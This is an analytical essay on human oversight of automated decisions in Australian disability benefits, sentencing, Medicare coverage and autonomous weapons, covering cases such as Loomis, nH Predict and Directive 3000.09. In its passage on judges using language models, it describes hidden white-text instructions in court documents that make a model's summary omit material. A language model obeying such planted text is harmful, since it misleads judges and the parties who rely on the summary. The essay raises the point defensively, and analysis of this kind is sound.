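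The government can therefore fairly say that the law doesn't let a computer weigh up a person's circumstances. But the law leaves it to the chief executive to turn judgements into objective conditions. For example, whether a person "needs help with dressing" isn't objective enough for a program, so it could be replaced by whether she scored below 12 on a questionnaire. A computer could read that score perfectly even if the questionnaire were a poor measure of her need. The requirement for consistency with the chief executive's own decisions offers some protection, but the chief executive also judges whether the instrument meets it.

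Brennan and colleagues say that, as far as they know, automating discretionary decisions is unprecedented in Australian law, and that the law must not be a "blank cheque". They object in particular to the minister's power to add other parts of the NDIS law to the list of provisions a computer may apply. Parliament can overturn the minister's additions, but not the chief executive's instrument, which contains the decision rules. So far the list covers payment claims, maximum prices and the section on what goes into existing support plans. The government says it included that section so that programs could sort supports into consistent groups, though the listing doesn't limit them to sorting. The government is also considering automated checks of applicants' age and residency.

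Only the chief executive can replace a program's decision with a better one, and the chief executive cannot delegate this power. The government presents this as a way to keep responsibility at the top. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck, because staff who notice an error couldn't use the power to correct it. If programs got one claim in a thousand wrong, there would be about 660 errors a day. An official who sees a mistake ought to be able to fix it, even if some claimants could submit a corrected claim or ask for a review.

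Critics also worry about review. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to make sure that automated decisions are lawful, but failing to do so doesn't make a decision invalid. The government says that otherwise thousands of payments a day could be in doubt. That concern is reasonable for payments people have already received, but less so for refusals. According to the memorandum, rights of appeal stay the same whether a person or a program decides, and the courts can still review decisions.

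Brennan and colleagues make a stronger case about the planned rules for new support plans. An assessor would interview the person, and a tool called I-CAN would generate a plan that staff could not amend. A tribunal could order another assessment but no longer change the plan. In 2024–25, 73 per cent of the NDIS cases brought to the tribunal ended with a changed decision. People who appeal aren't typical, so this isn't the agency's error rate, but it suggests that the tribunal's power to change plans matters a great deal. An agency spokesperson said I-CAN was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that involving a person makes a decision less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

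The safeguards in the new law might not apply to such a tool. According to the Parliament of Australia's memorandum, an agency generally needs no special authority to use a program that performs calculations or recommends an outcome to an official. Britain has much the same gap.

Brennan and colleagues would ban the automation of discretion in general but allow it where the result clearly benefits the person. A program could then approve a wheelchair but not refuse one. This would save staff time on easy approvals and leave people to make the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. It would also tend to raise spending, because nobody would review overly generous decisions, whereas the government passed the law largely to slow the scheme's growth. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) proposed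 banning all automated decisions.

Parliament did neither. In July the government agreed that the chief executive must publish each instrument in draft seven days before making it, which is enough time for people to read it but leaves little time to change it. The Senate then passed the bill with 63 amendments, but none that independent senators or advocates wanted, according to abilityNEWS's *Parliament passed the NDIS changes. It hasn’t resolved what these are* (2026). The government's summary of the amendments, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists nothing on automation. The bill became law on 20 August 2026, and the automation provisions took effect a week later.

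The federal government is still developing a wider framework for automated decisions. The Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider consistent rules for these decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on them in late 2024. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework to make such decisions "fair, accurate and transparent", iTnews reports. Parliament gave the disability agency its new powers before the general rules were settled. The framework could still affect the scheme, because the minister can consider government-wide policy before allowing computers to apply more of the law. It would help claimants more if it also covered recommendations that strongly influence an official, as Brennan and colleagues propose.

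### One care claim under three laws

The woman who needs help at home shows how these laws differ. Suppose the office has to check her income, and then has a discretion over how many hours of care to grant. The table applies each country's rules as if they governed her benefit:

| | Software checks her income and decides whether she qualifies | Software sets her hours of care | A caseworker approves the software's proposed hours |
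|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (section 35a) | Allowed if another law authorises it | Not allowed, because the office has discretion | Section 35a doesn't apply |
| UK (Articles 22A to 22D) | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards if she explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and there is a substantial public interest | Safeguards don't apply if the caseworker is meaningfully involved |
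| Australia (NDIS law) | Allowed if the provision is on the list and any instrument it needs is in place | Allowed if the provision is on the list and her case fits the chief executive's instrument | Generally needs no special authority |

The laws differ most over her care and least over her income. In Germany the legislature would have to change the law before software could set her hours of care. In Britain a suitable law could let software set them, and she could then ask for a person to step in. In Australia, once her benefit was on the list, the head of the agency could write the rule. It might grant four hours to anyone who can walk 50 metres and has a relative nearby. The woman would fit that rule, so unless she asked for a review, nobody would consider that her daughter is close to exhaustion.

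None of these laws gives her much protection if a caseworker approves the software's proposal after a quick look. In Germany she could use the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the caseworker relied so strongly on the software that its proposal was the real decision. British courts no longer have to follow new EU rulings, but she could argue that the caseworker was not meaningfully involved, or that the office had fettered its discretion or failed to check the software. She could also argue fettering in Australia, unless a statute had removed the discretion. To make any of these arguments, she would have to find out that software had proposed her hours. Australia's new duty to tell people about automation covers only actions that a program takes itself, so a letter signed by the caseworker might not mention the software.

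## Sentencing, medical care and the use of force

Courts, health insurers and armies also reserve some decisions for people. A Wisconsin judge may "consider" a risk score, a clinician in California must determine whether care is medically necessary, and American weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Each phrase leaves open how much the person has to do.

### Sentencing after *Loomis*

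Some of a sentencing judge's work is calculation. The maximum penalty, the credit for days spent in custody and the risk score that many American courts receive all come from applying a procedure to records. The judge still has to decide how much punishment the offender deserves and how to weigh that against the offender's chances of reform and public safety. A risk score has some bearing on reform and safety, but none on what the offender deserves.

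Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences and said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS risk scores, which were high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

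Loomis argued on appeal that the score violated his right to due process. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not test its accuracy. The score also described people like him rather than him in particular, and it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but limited how judges may use a score.

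A judge may use a risk score to divert a low-risk offender from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of probation. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

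The permitted and forbidden uses of the score are hard to separate. If two men with similar crimes and histories are both likely to go to prison, the ruling allows the judge to send one to a treatment programme instead because his score is low. The other has a high score and goes to prison. Even if the judge never counted the high score against him, he would have avoided prison with a low one.

Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now include five warnings for the judge. The method for calculating the scores is secret. The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The program compares offenders with a national sample, and in 2016 nobody had yet validated the scores for Wisconsin. Finally, the program was built to help prison and probation staff, not sentencing judges. These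 warnings are fair, but a judge who reads them still doesn't know how much to discount a score, such as whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4.

The trial judge said later that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, in which case the score was of no use to him, but he had seen it before he chose the sentence, so he could not really know. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, meaning depend on it. To tell considering from relying, somebody has to know what the judge would have done without the score. A judge could show this by writing down a provisional sentence before looking at the score, but the ruling doesn't require it.

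Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that her own court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. A trial judge with several cases to hear in a morning is unlikely to understand such a tool better than the state's highest court did after full written argument.

### What judges may do with language models

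COMPAS gives a judge a few numbers, whereas a language model can draft the whole judgment. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) accepts AI for summarising documents, preparing talks and handling emails. It advises against using AI for legal research that the judge can't verify. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the grounds that current public chatbots don't reason convincingly. That reason is already weak, because law professors in a blind test preferred an AI's answers to their colleagues'.

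The guidance has a firmer basis in two rules that don't depend on the quality of the software. Judges are personally responsible for everything they issue, and they must always read the underlying documents. The second rule also helps guard against hidden instructions. Somebody can add an instruction to a court document in white text on a white background, which a judge won't see but a model will read. The model's summary may then leave out whatever that person wanted left out.

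Even an honest summary of 400 pages of evidence involves deciding what matters in them. A judge who reads all of the evidence can correct the summary, but loses much of the time it saved. The Judiciary of England and Wales doesn't generally require judges to say how they prepared a judgment, so the losing party has no easy way to find out whether the judge read the evidence or only the summary.

China's written rule is stricter. In December 2022 its Supreme People's Court declared that AI must not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and that its output is only for reference. This is closer to Weizenbaum's position than to Moor's, because no test result could change it. But some Chinese courts use software that warns when a draft judgment departs from results in similar cases. A judge who has to explain each departure is under the same pressure as the housing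 officers whose manager counted their departures.

Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing a robot judge for small claims, though the country is often said to have one. Germany's procedure for collecting debts comes closer to one. A creditor fills in a form, and the court's computers check it and issue an order to pay. In the order, the court tells the debtor that it has not examined whether the debt exists. If the debtor objects within two weeks, the creditor has to take the dispute to an ordinary court, where a judge can hear both sides. Otherwise the creditor can move on to enforcement.

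This works because most unpaid bills are undisputed, so there is nothing to judge. The software never settles disputes. But it relies on the debtor to raise them, and someone who misses the letter or is afraid of courts may pay money she doesn't owe, as happened with Robodebt.

### The dispute over nH Predict

Health insurers can calculate whether a patient has cover, how many days she has used and how long similar patients stayed in a nursing facility, but deciding whether she still needs to be there takes judgement. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, pays for a stay if she needs skilled care every day and "as a practical matter" can get it only in such a facility. A woman recovering from a broken hip may be able to walk with a frame after 17 days, as the average patient does, but still need to stay because she lives alone at the top of two flights of stairs.

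About half of Medicare's members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. UnitedHealthcare is the largest of these insurers. Its parent company also owns naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay. naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient will need that care, based on similar patients.

In 2023 patients and their families sued, alleging that the companies had used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports their claim, based on an investigation by the health news site STAT, that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the forecasts. STAT also reported a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 17-day stay, that is about four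 hours. Staff had almost no room for judgement if the target applied to each patient, but they could have had considerable room if it applied to the average of many patients.

UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use its forecast to plan for the patient's return home, and in May 2023 they stopped using it for admission decisions.

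The memorandum also says that the forecast helps coordinators choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. The timing of that review could affect the outcome even if no doctor ever saw the forecast. A patient reviewed on day 15 can lose her cover that week, while a review on day 25 would have given her ten more days to recover. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a rule about who signs the refusal would not prevent it.

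No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, which depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In an order of 9 March 2026 in *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken, et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, a second judge, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, told the companies to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether they designed it to replace doctors, and how they evaluate and pay the staff who use it. She put off deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In September the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

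*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company was automating parts of the process in those years, but the investigators did not show that software caused the rise. They called the figures troubling whether software or people were responsible. In one internal test of a different program, reviews became faster and refusals more common. According to the minutes, this was due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, some of the extra refusals may have been correct.

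### Whether a clinician's signature changes the outcome

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician who is competent in the specific issue may decide that care is unnecessary, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software that insurers use in these reviews may not base its conclusions solely on group data, as Loomis complained that COMPAS did. The law seems to let insurers use software to approve care, since it bars software only from decisions that go against the patient.

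It would probably not have helped the patients in the nH Predict case, even in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. But UnitedHealthcare and its main competitors say they already follow much the same principle. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote in July that each insurer had insisted that human reviewers made all final refusals. The record of those refusals is therefore some evidence of how well a human reviewer's approval protects patients.

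The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024, in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed against 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. Applied to 10,000 requests, these rates give:

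| | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests refused | 1,200 |
| Refusals appealed | 216 |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | 205 |
| Refusals never appealed | 984 |

If every reversal corrected a mistake, the insurers made at least 205 mistakes, and about 1,140 if the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong just as often. The real figure is probably between the two, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some reversals may have followed new evidence. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 per cent of appealed refusals, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

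These figures aren't evidence against nH Predict if, as the company says, its staff had stopped using it for admissions a year earlier. But they suggest that a human reviewer's approval is a weak safeguard, with or without an algorithm. People presumably handled the appeals too, and they reached the opposite result almost every time. It would be useful to compare how long each group of reviewers spent on a file, what documents each had, and whether anybody counted their refusals.

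California's law requires the clinician who does the first review to look at the individual patient. The section that the bill amended also requires the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of whoever was responsible for a refusal. A reviewer who expects a call from that doctor has a reason to read the file. But the law sets no minimum time for the review, and it doesn't stop the insurer from showing clinicians the software's conclusion before they read the file.

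Money can also influence the clinician. In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which technology companies review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations. The pilot applies to the traditional public scheme, which had rarely required approval in advance. It covers six states, which CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. CMS plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031 and says licensed clinicians will finalise every refusal.

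The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the companies receive a share of the savings. With a hypothetical share of 10 per cent, refusing a $20,000 operation could earn a company $2,000, and approving it would earn nothing. CMS believes the companies will have no incentive to refuse wrongly, because it will monitor refusals and can cut a company's payments or remove it. That could work if CMS finds most of the wrongful refusals. If it learns of them mainly through appeals, and only about one refusal in five leads to an appeal, as with the nursing facilities, many wrongful refusals will still earn the companies money.

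Outsiders can't easily check the algorithm's logic or the payment terms. CMS and Humata, one of the companies, both declined to explain them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*. The EFF, a digital rights group, sued for records and obtained about 1,000 pages, which it says show widespread delays and refusals and reports of harm to patients. Some of the records are complaints from doctors and hospitals, which show real problems but not how common they are. Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that a finding by Congress's audit office has exposed the pilot to repeal.

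CMS could test whether the clinicians' signatures change anything by having doctors with no share in the savings review a random sample of refusals without seeing the software's conclusion. If those doctors approved many of the treatments, the original signatures would have been a weak check on the software.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in weapons

Software on a warship can calculate an approaching missile's speed and when it will hit. Deciding whether a person on a battlefield is a fighter or a civilian often takes judgement. So does applying the rule of proportionality in the laws of war, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit of measurement, and experienced officers can disagree about the same case.

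Armed forces have used automatic defences against missiles for decades, and they now use AI models to summarise intelligence and help with planning. The main American policy on autonomy is the defence department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The department must design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

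The phrase does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, and the directive doesn't define "appropriate". American officials told a UN meeting in 2018 that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon and can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. The directive does require realistic testing, training for operators and legal review. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the department exempts some defensive systems and can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need.

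A commander can therefore make the judgement before the attack. A captain who switches on an automatic defence for an hour in empty sea has judged that anything approaching at missile speed will be a missile. That is reasonable, because she can foresee nearly everything the system might meet. If she activated a weapon for a week over a large town, she could foresee very little, and she would be deciding much as the housing committee did when it set its points without having heard of the mother and her children. How far a commander's judgement covers the individual case depends largely on the size of the area, the length of time and how predictable the surroundings are. The directive would be clearer if it set limits on these.

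Speed is the strongest reason for automation. If a ship detects missiles 20 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre a second, they arrive in 20 seconds. An officer who takes eight seconds to check and approve each response can deal with two missiles, and the third will hit the ship. Jamming adds to the pressure to automate, because a weapon that has lost its radio link can't receive an officer's approval. When one side automates, its opponent has less time to react and so more reason to automate too.

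Human oversight helps little when there is no time to think. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the soldiers operating it had very little time to question that. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a false alarm when computers showed five American missiles approaching, because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Petrov had a few minutes and a rough idea of the right answer, which Cooley thought anyone needs to use a computer safely.

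The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine feels no fear or anger and doesn't take revenge. It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property without need. That figure is a serious consideration against reserving these decisions for people.

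One reply is that Arkin compares a well-designed machine with soldiers at their worst. An army could also build a bad machine, or send a good one against civilians, and the machine might be unable to refuse, whereas some soldiers do refuse unlawful orders. Any fault in a machine would also be present in every copy. Another reply is that some of the machine's abilities are easier to test than others. Experiments could show that machines had become better than soldiers at recognising an ambulance, as they may well do. It is much harder to see how an experiment could show that a machine was better at judging whether ten civilian deaths would be excessive. Arkin's argument is most persuasive for software that stops an attack, for instance by warning that a building is a hospital, because a person still has to decide to fire.

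### Anthropic, the defence department and the UN talks

In early 2026 the vagueness of the American policy mattered in a contract dispute. The AI company Anthropic had agreed to supply its Claude models to the defence department, but did not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman said it had no interest in either use, but officials objected to a supplier setting limits on military operations.

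In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits. He argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might be important for defence. This is Moor's kind of objection, which better test results could remove. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

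Both sides had a reasonable point about who should decide. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a military that depends on a company's permission could lose it during a war. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit when no law or treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons and the directive is a policy the department can change by itself. Anthropic's contract would have ruled out weapons that the directive allows.

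A treaty would settle more than a contract can. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. Their draft text refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which goes further than the American phrase by including "control". In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging the experts to complete the elements of an agreement. The United States and Russia were among the five against. The resolution is not binding, and the Geneva group works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

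### How the three fields differ

| | Sentencing | Medical necessity | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo an error? | A court can shorten a sentence but can't give back years served | An appeal can restore payment, but the patient may have missed the best time to recover | Not if someone has died |
| Can anyone score the outcome? | Partly for reoffending, not for what the offender deserved | Partly for recovery, not for how much risk a patient should bear | Sometimes for whether the target was military, not for whether the harm was excessive |
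| How long is there to decide? | Usually days or weeks | In California, up to five working days, or 72 hours if urgent | From seconds to months |
| Who answers for it? | A named judge, who gives reasons in public | A clinician and an insurer that may save money by refusing | A commander and a government |

The last row looks strongest for sentencing, because an offender knows who sentenced him and can appeal against the stated reasons. It is weakest for the use of force, because a commander's liability under military law generally depends on whether she acted reasonably given what she knew. If she trusted a well-tested weapon and it killed a family, she may have committed no crime. Surviving relatives would have to seek redress from the government that approved the weapon, which may be an enemy government.

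Judges and most clinicians have enough time to form their own view before they see a score, so the usual excuse for showing them the software's answer first is convenience. In missile defence, a ship's captain may have only 20 seconds, which is too short for this. But many attacks take hours or days to plan, and the captain's lack of time doesn't justify automating those.

The proposal for Australian disability support, to let software approve a wheelchair but not refuse one, could also work in parts of these three fields. California's law already does something similar for medical care, where a mistaken approval mostly costs money. In sentencing, a low score could keep someone out of prison but a high one could never be used to send them there, though a person released by mistake may hurt somebody. For most uses of force, software could cancel an attack but not start one. Missile defence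 is again the exception, because if the software holds fire by mistake, a missile can sink the ship.
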